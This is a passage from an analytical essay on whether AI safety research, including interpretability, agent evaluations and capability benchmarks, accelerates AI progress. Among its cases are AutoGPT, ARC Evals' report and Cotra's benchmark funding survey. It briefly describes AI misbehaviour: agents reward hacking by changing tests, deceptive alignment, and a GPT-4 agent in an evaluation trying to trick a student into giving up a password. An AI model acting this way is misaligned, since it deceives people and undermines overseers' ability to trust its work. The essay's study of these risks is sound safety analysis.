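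The division of labour in these hybrids is also evidence against interpretability having contributed much to their design. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the attention layers retrieve information, while the recurrent layers help determine what to retrieve. The induction-heads work gave designers a reason to build recall into the recurrent layers, which need less compute, but developers largely left it to attention. The small difference between the two hybrids in the H3 paper had already suggested that the contribution was limited.

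The same formula as before still gives a rough figure. If the induction-heads work brought these layers forward by six months, and one twentieth of progress since then depends on them, it brought later systems forward by about nine days. Both inputs are guesses. Six months is probably too high, because associative recall had been in print since 2016. The one-twentieth share could grow, however, because layers that need little compute matter more as models work through longer texts.

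### Three answers about publishing

H3 was one reason Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, wrote a joint post in April 2023 on whether to publish interpretability work. They argued that no general answer exists, and that researchers should weigh how much a particular finding helps alignment against how much it could help someone build stronger models. They recommended publishing a finding widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and showing it first to a few trusted people and organisations if it has a lot.

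One of their examples is superposition, a network's tendency to store more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A technique that only separates the overlapping concepts seems fairly safe to release. A fundamental insight into transformers that let people decode such concepts everywhere would be more likely to help developers build stronger models.

Authors have to make this judgement before anyone has used the finding. A researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, called Lucius in their post, expected that people would often learn only years later which insights had helped which side. He thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, as an ordinary computer program. Anyone who could do that could probably build much better models too. In his view, interpretability is safe today mainly because it doesn't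 yet work well, and it will become more dangerous as it becomes more useful.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of MIRI supported the research but similarly expected the field to stumble on serious capability gains before it learned enough to make AI safe. He therefore proposed a network across organisations whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. This is more open than MIRI's own rule. Soares conceded that secrecy would hinder both research and the growth of the field, and that the field was probably not yet close to dangerous insights. He also thought that keeping direct work on capabilities private mattered far more.

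The best objection to his proposal is that much of interpretability's output is software for looking inside models, and software gets better because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. A closed group might still find a single great insight. The commenter who argued this imagined a long series of changes that each improve some quality by 10 per cent. Twenty such changes would make a tool almost seven times better, but a small network might complete only a few of them. He would accept AI arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where everyone could easily inspect their models and did so.

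Nanda also opposed closure, for a different reason. He thought the important choice was what to work on, because a project that would do harm if published is usually best avoided altogether. In his view, newcomers in particular worried far too much, since a first project almost never affects anything. He also wanted to attract academics who care about capabilities, and thought persuading them to study how models work was a gain even if some of their results had other uses.

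Some researchers go further and say the record already shows that interpretability does little to help build stronger models. One of them, in another forum discussion, put the field's side effects on capabilities at practically zero and asked for a single substantial advance in the state of the art that interpretability had decisively influenced. Someone replied with the Hyena architecture. A commenter on Soares's post had found only two language model papers that used interpretability to improve capabilities, both from the same laboratory.

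That record is good evidence about the average paper, but it can't rule out a rare large effect. Suppose a hundred interpretability papers had produced no large gain. The true rate of harmful papers could still be as high as 3 in 100, since at that rate a hundred papers in a row would all be harmless about one time in twenty. If each harmful paper saved builders six months, the expected speedup would be up to five days per paper. Hobbhahn and Chan made the same point without numbers. They warned that a few publications will have most of the impact, and that five harmless ones are little evidence about the sixth. The calculation also assumes that future papers will resemble past ones, which Soares and Lucius deny.

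Both sides also use the head count that came up in the argument over Leake's post. Some conclude from it that publishing helps the smaller field more, while a commenter on the case study concluded that builders would get most of the use out of any finding because there are more of them. These arguments partly cancel out, because ten times as many readers may find ten times as many uses, but their field is already producing ten times as much. The remaining difference is how useful the finding is to a typical researcher on each side, which varies from one finding to another.

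This favours Hobbhahn and Chan's test over a general rule, though the induction-heads paper would have been a hard case for that test. In early 2022 a careful reviewer could have predicted that designers might find the paper interesting, but could hardly have predicted that its main use would be to draw attention to a puzzle from 2016. If the reviewer had held it back, alignment researchers would have lost one of the clearest explanations yet of how a language model does something.

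### Measuring the side effects

The researcher who asked for an example also wanted to replace intuition with data, using the before-and-after comparison of safety and general ability that *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends. Some interpretability methods may even reduce capabilities on that measure. Stephen Casper, another researcher Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, noted that techniques for making a network easier to understand often make it worse at its task.

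Richard Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), applied a related idea to the tests themselves. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, so that a developer could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They first collected the results of dozens of models on standard tests of ability and rescaled each test so that its scores had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Writing *z*ᵢⱼ for the rescaled score of model *i* on test *j*, they gave each model a capability score

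*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ.

They chose the weights *w*ⱼ by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The resulting score captured about three quarters of the variation, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

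For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. For calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, the correlation was above 0.9 using the Brier score but only about 0.2 using a measure of calibration errors alone.

A small example shows why those two differ. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, and another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are

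0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The second model looks much better on a supposed test of calibration only because it knows more.

This method is good at catching that kind of mistake, but it isn't enough to decide whether to publish. A correlation across existing models shows that larger and better-trained models tend to score higher on a safety test. It doesn't show that work on the test makes models more capable, and a new technique might raise safety scores without raising capability, or the reverse. The method also doesn't measure what other people do with an idea. The induction-heads paper changed no model's score, so a before-and-after comparison would have found no side effect, yet H3, which drew on the paper, appeared later that year.

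Experiments that change one part of a model and hold the rest fixed come closer to measuring what interpretability research contributes. In one, the H3 comparison, a layer designed for recall improved perplexity by 3 points without attention and by 0.2 with it. But this measures only the value of the layer. Estimating the value of the interpretability paper would also require judging how soon the Stanford group, or anyone else, would have tried the 2016 puzzle without the paper.

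## Christiano's 2023 case for sharing what language model agents can do

Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities can also give others ideas for making models more capable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document about the model's risks. The card described tests that a small group called ARC Evals had run to see how well GPT-4 could act on its own. This description inspired Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a games and software company, to build a program called AutoGPT.

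AutoGPT is a language model agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly, with tools and memory, to carry out a task with many steps. Suppose a user asks it to find the cheapest way to ship a piano from Leeds to Lisbon. The program prompts the model for a first step, which might be a web search. It runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. The loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

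Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* dates the program's release to 30 March, sixteen days after GPT-4's. By 21 April it had more than 100,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, that was more than the programming language Go had, although it was unclear how useful such agents were for real tasks.

Richards himself linked AutoGPT to the system card, in a written exchange cited in ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*. So a description written for safety reasons did lead someone to build an agent. ARC Evals thought a similar project would soon have appeared anyway, because LangChain, a toolkit for building such programs, had developed independently before the group published anything. If somebody else would have built AutoGPT two months later, and one twentieth of progress depended on it, the system card brought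 later systems forward by three days. One twentieth is probably too high, since Paul Christiano thought that AutoGPT became popular before it worked. Its popularity may have had more effect than the program itself, by persuading developers and investors that agents deserved attention.

### What ARC Evals published and withheld

ARC Evals, now called METR, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano headed. An early description by METR also lists him as an adviser to the project. Barnes, who led the project, said in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that she wanted someone to check potentially dangerous systems before they got access to the internet.

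The group published its first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), on 1 August 2023. The group tested four agents, built on versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks, looking for early signs of what it called autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent with this ability could make money, use it to get computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a strategy failed. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to giving a small open model further training.

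The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the hardest, a GPT-4 agent had to trick a student volunteer into revealing a university password. The agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched someone else with the student's name, made an unconvincing login page and then got stuck clicking on the wrong part of a web host's site.

The report outlined how the agents worked, but ARC Evals withheld their code, the complete transcripts and its more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. For each task, the report gave the number of agents that succeeded. After a reader worried that companies would compete for the best score, a member of the group noted that reporting results this way made it harder to compare different companies' models.

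ARC Evals' best guess was that publishing more would reduce risk, and that most people with a stake in the decision would approve. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, so it erred on the side of caution for the time being. Bostrom and colleagues had suggested deferring to a majority when any one person could publish. ARC Evals was more cautious, because it let a minority's concerns prevail. Its general rule, given in METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, was to impose risks on society only if they were small compared with those that AI developers imposed, and only if the benefits were large enough.

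The group offered safety researchers more access on request and planned to share some of the unpublished material with AI companies and policymakers. Withholding the material from the public does little to slow the companies best able to build stronger agents, since they are among the few who may see it.

In *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, Thomas Broadley describes taking about a month to match the published results with a GPT-4 agent that he wrote himself and ran on his laptop. It completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed, and also set up a Bitcoin wallet. He didn't attempt three of the tasks, which he thought it would almost certainly fail. He hesitated to release his code because he feared accidentally advancing the frontier of agents, although every technique he had used was already on the internet. He later released the agent as part of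 a METR toolkit.

Keeping the code private therefore delayed a determined programmer by a few weeks at most. The unpublished transcripts might have been more useful to someone trying to improve an agent, which Broadley wasn't doing.

They might also have helped readers interpret the failures, because a reader who sees only that an agent failed can't tell whether the model was incapable or the program around it was poor. One reader, who had never used an agent before, claimed to have achieved one of the report's goals with a publicly available agent in about 20 minutes. A member of ARC Evals replied that the report was meant to explain a method of testing, and that other agents could almost certainly do better. The report had included a similar warning.

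### What Christiano wanted to share

Christiano published *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* on 31 July, the day before ARC Evals' report. He wrote it at the team's request but spoke only for himself. He wanted the team to share its test tasks and methods, the results for particular agents, and those agents' strengths and weaknesses. He was also willing to share design details that slightly improved on the state of the art if they were hard to separate from the results. He did not want safety researchers to set out to build better agents, because capabilities researchers would already be looking for the same improvements.

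Part of Christiano's case was that language model agents are an unusually safe way to get more out of AI. A developer can either train a more powerful model or build a better program around an existing one. In a program such as AutoGPT, the model proposes steps that anyone can read and that a person would recognise as sensible. A system trained end to end is instead rewarded for its final results, and it may reach them by steps that nobody would have chosen or can follow.

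If a company trained the piano agent by rewarding it for booking cheap shipments, the agent might learn to leave out the insurance. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. An agent that only takes steps a person would approve of has no score to maximize. Christiano thought such agents might become as useful as people "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking".

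Better agents would also let developers get the same usefulness from weaker models. Christiano thought this would reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. He expected that risk to grow with the complexity of the model that developers train end to end.

### A day now and a day later

Christiano also worried about an overhang. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and agents turned out to be important, a small extra investment could later produce a sudden jump in ability. Finding the easy improvements early would leave fewer to be found in a rush later.

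Suppose that in 2023 hobbyists discover a better way for agents to keep notes, which a large company would otherwise have discovered in 2024. Agents are better for a year, until the company would have made the discovery anyway. If nothing else has changed, dangerous AI arrives on the same date as it would have without the hobbyists. But if the better agents also attracted new investors in 2023, AI stays somewhat ahead of where it would have been.

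Christiano put rough numbers on this. If better agents bring progress forward by one day now, later progress slows by *r* days, because the easy improvements are gone. If each of those later days is worth *v* present days, the net value in present days is

*rv* − 1.

He guessed that *r* was 0.5 and *v* was 2, which gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. With these numbers, it makes no difference whether agents improve sooner. He was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, and the result varies widely over that range.

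| Days recovered later (*r*) | A later day is worth 1 present day | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano valued later days more highly because researchers could then study dangerous behaviour in systems closer to the ones they feared. He also expected governments to respond mainly to what AI could do. He thought an extra day for policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times. That would justify the last column, at least for policy. But if *r* is 0, no time is regained later, so the value of later time doesn't matter.

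Christiano didn't think all acceleration is offset in this way. If every part of AI development moved forward by one day, dangerous systems would arrive exactly one day sooner, so *r* has to average zero across all kinds of progress. He expected *r* to be positive in areas with low investment and negative in areas with high investment. He estimated that it was above zero for software and well below zero for computer chips.

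He also thought the world would now be safer if it had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and worse computers, because spending much more on the next model would have been too difficult. By 2023 he was less sure that acceleration could help, and thought it harmful on balance, because society had begun to invest heavily in understanding AI and adapting to it.

Several readers questioned the estimate for agents. One pointed out that people who build agents now will be better at building them later, when the models are stronger. That experience would reduce *r* even if the easy improvements run out. Another noted that the argument only works if the next jump in ability isn't itself catastrophic, because a catastrophe then would mean that nobody gets any of the later days.

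Christiano's own reasoning implies that *r* also falls as companies invest more in agents. His argument was strongest when hobbyists were doing much of the work. Once large companies treat agents as a main product, few improvements will sit unused for long, so there is less overhang for early disclosure to reduce.

### Who learns more from an evaluation

Christiano thought sharing test results was worthwhile even if agents weren't safe, because people who underestimate AI will take too few precautions. A company deciding how well to guard a model's weights, for example, has to judge how much harm a thief could do with them. Even a cautious company can fail if it wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from real use. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of per cent, and thought this mattered most over the next few years, when people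 were most likely to be taken by surprise.

Christiano expected the same information to speed up AI much less. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what they can do, so a clear written account is most useful to everyone else. Those most eager to build larger models were already short of chips, money and trained staff, and more enthusiasm wouldn't quickly remove those shortages. Because he attributed recent progress mainly to scale and efficiency, he expected most of any acceleration to come through investment.

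AutoGPT is some evidence for his view of who gets surprised. One reader wrote that a few people had expected such agents, but that AutoGPT had surprised many people concerned about alignment. The reader feared that secrecy could leave safety researchers uninformed while capabilities researchers kept talking to each other, but still thought most secrecy policies should remain unchanged for now.

AutoGPT also counts against part of Christiano's argument. Richards was not a researcher at a leading laboratory, but he found something useful in the system card. Outsiders who learn what a model can do may start popular software projects as well as write to legislators.

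Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. Nobody has measured either one. If sharing reduced the risk from AI by 20 per cent, his guess would imply that the acceleration increased it by 2 to 4 per cent.

Christiano's guess rests partly on the overhang argument, because he gave the days recovered later as one reason to expect a small loss. If he had assumed that *r* was 0.4 and *v* was 2, bringing progress forward by a day would mean a net loss of 0.2 of a present day. If no days were recovered later, the loss would rise to a full day, five times as much, and the benefits would fall to between one and two times the loss. Sharing would still do at least as much good as harm, but a modest error elsewhere could reverse the result. These values are only an illustration, since Christiano didn't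 say how he reached his ratio.

Christiano acknowledged that it might look suspicious for so many arguments to point the same way, especially from someone who had encouraged the evaluation project. He answered that he had supported the project because he already held these views. That is reasonable, but it leaves his estimate without an independent check.

### Whether early progress brings more progress

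*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a February 2023 post by Conjecture's staff, had already argued that progress compounds. It was partly a reply to an earlier post by Christiano on training models with human feedback. Compounding means that *r* is below zero in Christiano's formula. If *r* is −0.5 and *v* is 2, a day gained now means a loss worth two present days.

Rohin Shah pointed out that the "small increase" in their graph equaled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. If a jump brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15, it equals five years of progress. An evaluation report would have to be extraordinary to have that effect.

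Under the steady exponential growth that Shah assumed, a one-day lead stays one day, so *r* is zero. This refutes Conjecture's graph, but it doesn't help Christiano's case much, because speeding up agents by a day then makes later AI arrive a full day sooner.

For *r* to be positive, something has to run short. Christiano's example was computer chips. If AI companies buy every available chip, they can train bigger models the next year. To grow again, they need TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, to make more chips, and after that they need new factories. He thought the previous ten years of AI supported this view. He said he had seen people assert that momentum works the other way but hadn't seen anyone set out the argument. A shortage is harder to see for agent programs than for chips, because anyone can copy a program for free and nobody knows how many good ideas are left.

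The Conjecture writers had other objections that don't depend on compounding. Nobody has a theory of which abilities are safe in which models, and a technique that is harmless with GPT-3 may not be harmless with its successors. If people learn the technique early, developers will build it into those later models from the start. The writers also feared that many safety researchers would each excuse a small acceleration, and that these would add up to a large one. They therefore wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment.

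A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* described two extreme cases. In the first, an overhang is the only thing standing between the world and AGI, so using it up early would obviously be bad. In the second, pressing a button produces half of the remaining progress at once, then stops all research until the world would have reached that point anyway. This would give people years to study powerful systems without bringing AGI any closer. The commenter thought real cases were too uncertain to assume they would work like the second, and that the prudent choice was usually to leave an overhang alone. Shah replied that acceleration has a downside and reducing an overhang has a benefit, and that people should argue about which is larger instead of demanding a higher standard of proof from one side.

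### How companies came to train agents

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to Christiano's account of what agents would be like. He wrote that AutoGPT didn't really work and that breaking a task into readable parts hardly ever helped the models of the time more than a good prompt did. He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated, game-like environments, which he considered among the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to align it.

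Christiano expected end-to-end training to make only a marginal difference to what agents could do. He offered to bet that written reasoning would improve models' answers by a growing margin, and that adding tools would too. Another reader mentioned Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, whose developers had shown that several parts of the program built around the language model improved its play. Habryka suspected that people built such elaborate programs because they couldn't train the model themselves. He thought OpenAI would mostly use reinforcement learning.

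ARC Evals found some evidence for each side. The quality of the program and the prompts seemed to have a large effect on what an agent could do. But the released version of GPT-4 also completed three more tasks than an earlier version. OpenAI had trained the released version further to make it more helpful and less harmful, without aiming that training at tasks of this kind.

Since then, companies have moved in the direction Habryka predicted. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written soon after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, cites reports that reinforcement learning had been a key part of training the latest systems. Its author had hoped that companies would keep to models trained on text, with only light further training. Gwern's *‘RL scaling’ directory* includes a 2025 article by Metz about start-ups that build copies of sites such as Amazon and Gmail so that AI agents can learn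 to use the internet. These copies, in which an agent can practise thousands of times, are very close to the environments Habryka had in mind.

In his replies, Christiano favoured a form of reinforcement learning in which an overseer judges each action on its merits, perhaps after reading a justification, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens next. The overseer would mark the piano agent down for proposing to leave out the insurance, however much money that saved. DeepSeek instead rewarded R1 for correct final answers, which leaves a model free to choose how it reaches them.

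Reward hacking also appeared sooner than Christiano had hoped. Agents trained on results found ways to pass tests without doing the work, for example by changing the test, at a time when they still needed people to supervise longer projects. This can happen even without such training, because an agent that keeps revising its work in response to feedback is already optimising for that feedback, and may cause harm that the feedback doesn't reflect.

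Christiano was right about the value of written reasoning and tools, which became central to the most capable systems. A supervisor can still read much of what an agent writes and see which tools it uses. This helps with oversight, but less than he expected in 2023, because training that rewards a model for results does little to make its written reasoning an honest account of how it got them.

### Whether capability evidence moved policy

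AI companies did write policies about dangerous capabilities, as Christiano had hoped, though events did not always follow the order he described. Wijk, Lin and colleagues observe in *RE-Bench* that these policies single out the automation of AI research by agents as a capability to watch for. They also say that few tests of that ability existed when they wrote, and that none was both highly realistic and directly comparable with human performance. In this case, companies were responding to a forecast, and METR, where most of the paper's authors worked, built the measurement afterwards.

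Published evaluations can also help show when a company's safety commitments should take effect. A company that promises stronger safeguards once its model can automate research needs a way to tell when it can, and outsiders need one too if they are to hold the company to its promise.

Government action is harder to trace to any particular disclosure. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which evaluates advanced models, made Christiano its head of AI safety, so at least one government wanted people who knew how to measure these abilities. But officials could also use the models themselves, read the news and listen to lobbyists. Christiano had expected capability information to be one extremely important influence on policy among others, unless a major accident happened first.

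### Which disclosures his argument still supports

The claim that agents would be built mostly from readable steps, with little end-to-end training, has proved wrong. The overhang argument was sound in principle but depended on companies neglecting agents, which they no longer do. Neither problem settles whether to publish evaluations. Habryka, who rejected the first claim, still thought that sharing information about what models can do was good overall. Christiano told another reader that, to accept his conclusion, it was enough to favour either sharing information about capabilities in general or making agents better.

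The general case for sharing is stronger. A public account of an agent's strengths and weaknesses gives officials and outside researchers information they can't easily get themselves, while the company that trained the agent probably has it already.

Sharing details of an agent's design requires more care now than it did in 2023. One reader proposed judging the danger of a test by whether people would try the same thing anyway. By that standard, giving an agent tools that thousands of users are about to give it adds little danger, but building a much better agent than anyone else would have built may add a good deal. Christiano was willing to publish small improvements because he thought they would push developers towards safer systems. If developers use them to train agents on results, that reason no longer applies, and the improvements have to be judged like any other contribution to capabilities.

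Christiano put test tasks first on his list of things to share, but he didn't discuss the risk that companies would train on them. In 2023 the tasks were useful mainly for measurement, and a person at ARC Evals judged whether each agent had succeeded. A company that trains agents by reinforcement learning needs many realistic tasks, preferably ones that a program can score. A well-designed public test can supply them, and once a company has trained on it, a high score is weaker evidence of what the agent can do elsewhere. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by publishing the results and a few examples while keeping most of the tasks private.

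## A funder's survey on capability benchmarks, and what followed

In the summer of 2023, Ajeya Cotra was funding technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. She wanted to pay researchers to test language model agents and share the results, as Christiano thought ARC Evals should do. She planned an open call for benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method for comparing AI systems.

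She expected the programme to bring superhuman AI closer. Benchmark results might attract investment by showing companies that agents were worth selling. Good tests might also help researchers find out faster which designs and training methods work. But she thought the benefits were larger. If superhuman AI was near, better measurements would convince more people of it and make it possible to set precautions that apply once a model reaches a given level of ability.

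### Thirty answers

Open Philanthropy could fund the programme without anyone else's agreement. Cotra wanted to check that she wasn't the lone optimist described in the unilateralist's curse, so she held something close to the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues had suggested. She emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, to find out whether most informed and thoughtful people in the field would stop the programme if they could. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI.

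Thirty of them replied, and seventeen let her name them, including Bostrom, Christiano, Soares, Habryka and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. She asked whether, all things considered, the call would be positive or negative.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions were less settled. When Cotra asked for their instinct before any deep thought, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn.

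Soares had no idea whether the programme would do more good than harm. He feared that tests would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. He didn't think anyone had a workable plan for responding to a warning, so even an accurate one might achieve little. He would rather have seen the effort go into hard limits on the abilities of current kinds of AI.

Habryka leaned positive, but said much depended on how much work on stronger agents the programme would pay for. Spending $5 million to train leading models in a wide variety of games seemed bad to him, but he thought training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably good on balance. He had raised the same worry about game-like training in his exchange with Christiano.

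### What the vote could settle

Cotra chose the voters, wrote the question and had already made up her mind. She began her email by saying that she wanted to launch the call, then said she thought its benefits outweighed the harm. One critic argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey, because Cotra strongly influenced funding in the field and the answers were not anonymous. Any respondent who might later need a grant had a reason to go easy on her plan.

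Some respondents were also close to Cotra. She mentions elsewhere that two of those she named, Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel, led other teams at Open Philanthropy. Christiano is her husband. She disclosed the marriage and barred ARC Evals from applying for the money because of it.

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, a majority of 53 per cent. The near-unanimity among those who replied may not hold for the whole group, since the share opposed could have been anywhere from 2 to 38 per cent. Cotra also reported that 29 of the 30 who replied would not vote to stop the programme. That figure counts the four who had no idea as willing to let it go ahead.

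Twenty-five respondents rated their views on the subject as fairly or very independent. That rules out simple deference, but they could still share the same errors. A majority vote protects against one person's unusual optimism better than against optimism that most of the field shares.

Cotra's decision to go by the majority also mattered. If she had let a minority's concerns prevail, as ARC Evals had a month earlier, Soares's doubts and the one negative vote might have delayed the call.

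Even a perfect poll on this question would not have measured acceleration, because Cotra did not ask anyone to estimate how much sooner AI would arrive. One respondent could have expected the benchmarks to bring dangerous AI forward by a day and do a little good, while another expected a month and a great deal of good, and both would have answered "positive". Cotra held a view of this kind herself. Her results show that many experienced people thought the benefits outweighed the harm of speeding up AI, however large they expected the speedup to be.

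She also asked them to ignore what else she could have done with the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was among the 11 most favourable, thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that she had something better to do.

### The money and its limits

Open Philanthropy opened two calls for proposals in November 2023, one for agent benchmarks and one for other evidence about the effects of language models, such as surveys and controlled trials. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra recalled receiving many applications for benchmarks and far fewer for anything else. She thought this was because other kinds of evidence are harder to design. By July 2024 Open Philanthropy had granted $25 million under the benchmark call and closed it.

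The foundation refused to fund projects whose main aim was to build a better agent. It allowed applicants to improve an agent's design incidentally, because each had to report how at least one agent performed on the new tasks, and a useful score requires a reasonably good agent. Max Nadeau, who worked on the calls, told applicants that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

The slides for that briefing, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, include a page on capabilities externalities. It suggests that some teams could reduce the risk of accelerating AI by not releasing their benchmarks, and gives the presenter's personal view that the benefits of most benchmarks outweigh the acceleration.

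How much a benchmark helps developers depends partly on its design. Open Philanthropy preferred tests whose scores would rise gradually, and suggested giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. Partial credit gives evaluators earlier warning of progress, but it would also give companies a finer reward signal for training. However, the foundation was also willing to fund tasks that cost thousands of dollars to run or that only a person could grade. Such tasks are poorly suited to reinforcement learning, which needs many cheap attempts.

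Someone later complained on a forum that at least two grants had gone to academics who were also building agents. Open Philanthropy had given Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who said his goal was to build intelligent agents. It had also given Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office work. Graham Neubig, who led that project, had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source agent that writes software.

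One respondent agreed that such grants could end up subsidising harmful work, but thought benchmarks were unusually safe to buy from such grantees, since a funder can see whether a benchmark is good. The respondent thought a benchmark could speed up research by giving people a target, and that this would matter more as AI came closer to having major effects. But the respondent also thought that developers who wanted a target would otherwise have used another benchmark about as good, while people trying to understand AI might have had nothing comparable. The respondent was still mildly sceptical of the grants because many such projects turn out to be underwhelming. Another respondent welcomed the prospect of drawing respected academics into AI safety, but put the cost at about $1.5 million and doubted that one new researcher would justify it.

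The rule against funding better agents applied to projects, so it could not prevent this overlap. People who know how to build an agent are often the best qualified to test one, and a grant that pays for a group's students and computing power may let the group spend other money on its agents. But both professors were already working on agents, so the grants could have sped up that work only slightly.

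Two other grants came closer to Cotra's original worry. Open Philanthropy gave $1,052,500 to the Algorithmic Research Group and $397,350 to Matthew Kenney, both to measure how well agents can speed up AI research and development. An early warning would be most valuable for this ability, and AI companies also have a strong reason to improve it.

### Benchmarks that filled up early

Cotra expected agents to reach near-maximum scores on the new benchmarks in two to three years. She later commented that agents were on course to do this on benchmarks of this kind by early 2025, after only 1 to 1.5 years. This faster pace was the main reason she came to expect advanced AI sooner, so benchmark results changed the views of at least one influential person.

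The speed is weak evidence that the programme accelerated anything. She based her estimate partly on METR's RE-Bench and a version of SWE-bench, a benchmark first released in October 2023, before the call opened. Agents were therefore also improving quickly on tests that her programme had little or no influence on.

In early 2025 the foundation opened another call for proposals, offering between $200,000 and $5 million per grant. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* asked for tests hard enough to take world-class experts several days, better evaluation methods, and better access for outside evaluators. According to Coefficient Giving, the new benchmarks had to measure abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, attacking computer systems or undermining human oversight. A week before the deadline, *Evals projects I'd like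 to see*, a post by a member of the foundation's staff, reported many strong proposals for benchmarks and asked for more on evaluation methods and outside access.

The new call took more account of the risk that developers would train on the tests. The 2023 call had left secrecy to each team's judgement, but Coefficient Giving now told applicants to keep a representative part of each benchmark private and to compare scores on the private and public parts. It also wanted someone to write guidance on disclosing results without turning dangerous abilities into targets for developers.

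A critic responded to the announcement that results from tests like RE-Bench or Cybench (a set of hacking tasks funded under the first call) couldn't inform any decision. An employee of the foundation replied that such results already informed companies' safety policies and proposals for governing AI, but that the tests would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them. The objection resembles Soares's. If test results don't change what companies or governments do, they don't justify even a small acceleration of AI.

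### Who uses the measurements

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a suitably skilled person. METR times people on tasks lasting from a few seconds to many hours, gives the same tasks to models, and fits a curve of success rate against task length to find each model's horizon.

METR published its graph of rising time horizons in March 2025. It quickly became one of the best-known results in AI safety, and forecasters have built predictions on it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that its design isn't good enough for something people treat as a bellwether of AI progress.

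Governments are the best-documented users of this kind of work. Coefficient Giving reports that the British and American AI safety institutes used Cybench and LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks also funded under the 2023 call, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. According to Open Philanthropy, the British institute also adopted METR's standard task format. The host of the 80,000 Hours interview described METR's research on autonomous abilities as very widely read in policy circles. These examples show that officials ran the tests and read the results, but not that doing so changed any particular law or decision.

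AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, often as part of a report on its dangers. Cotra approved of this in the same interview, but wanted companies to publish their best internal scores every three months, since a company could use a strong model for its own research long before selling it. She did not expect benchmarks alone to make anyone sound the alarm, because models eventually score near the top on each generation of tests, and harder tests replace them.

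The evidence about investors is much thinner. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post, says the graph has probably influenced significant investment decisions, but this is a suspicion based on anecdotes, and its author admits to having "not been in any boardrooms". An investor who quotes the graph in a presentation may have already decided to invest for other reasons, then looked for a chart to support the decision.

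A METR employee, giving a personal view, conceded that it is hard to draw attention to a measure like this amid massive hype without adding to it. The employee still thought the effect was strongly positive, because companies already believed that AI might soon improve itself and the public did not. METR had tried to limit competition between companies by not colouring the models by company on its graph, not publishing a leaderboard and keeping many of its tasks private.

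### From test to training target

SWE-bench takes real problems from software projects on GitHub and uses automated tests to check whether a model has fixed them. This makes the benchmark realistic and easy to score. The same design is also easy to copy, because a developer can collect other problems in the same way and train a model by rewarding it whenever the tests pass.

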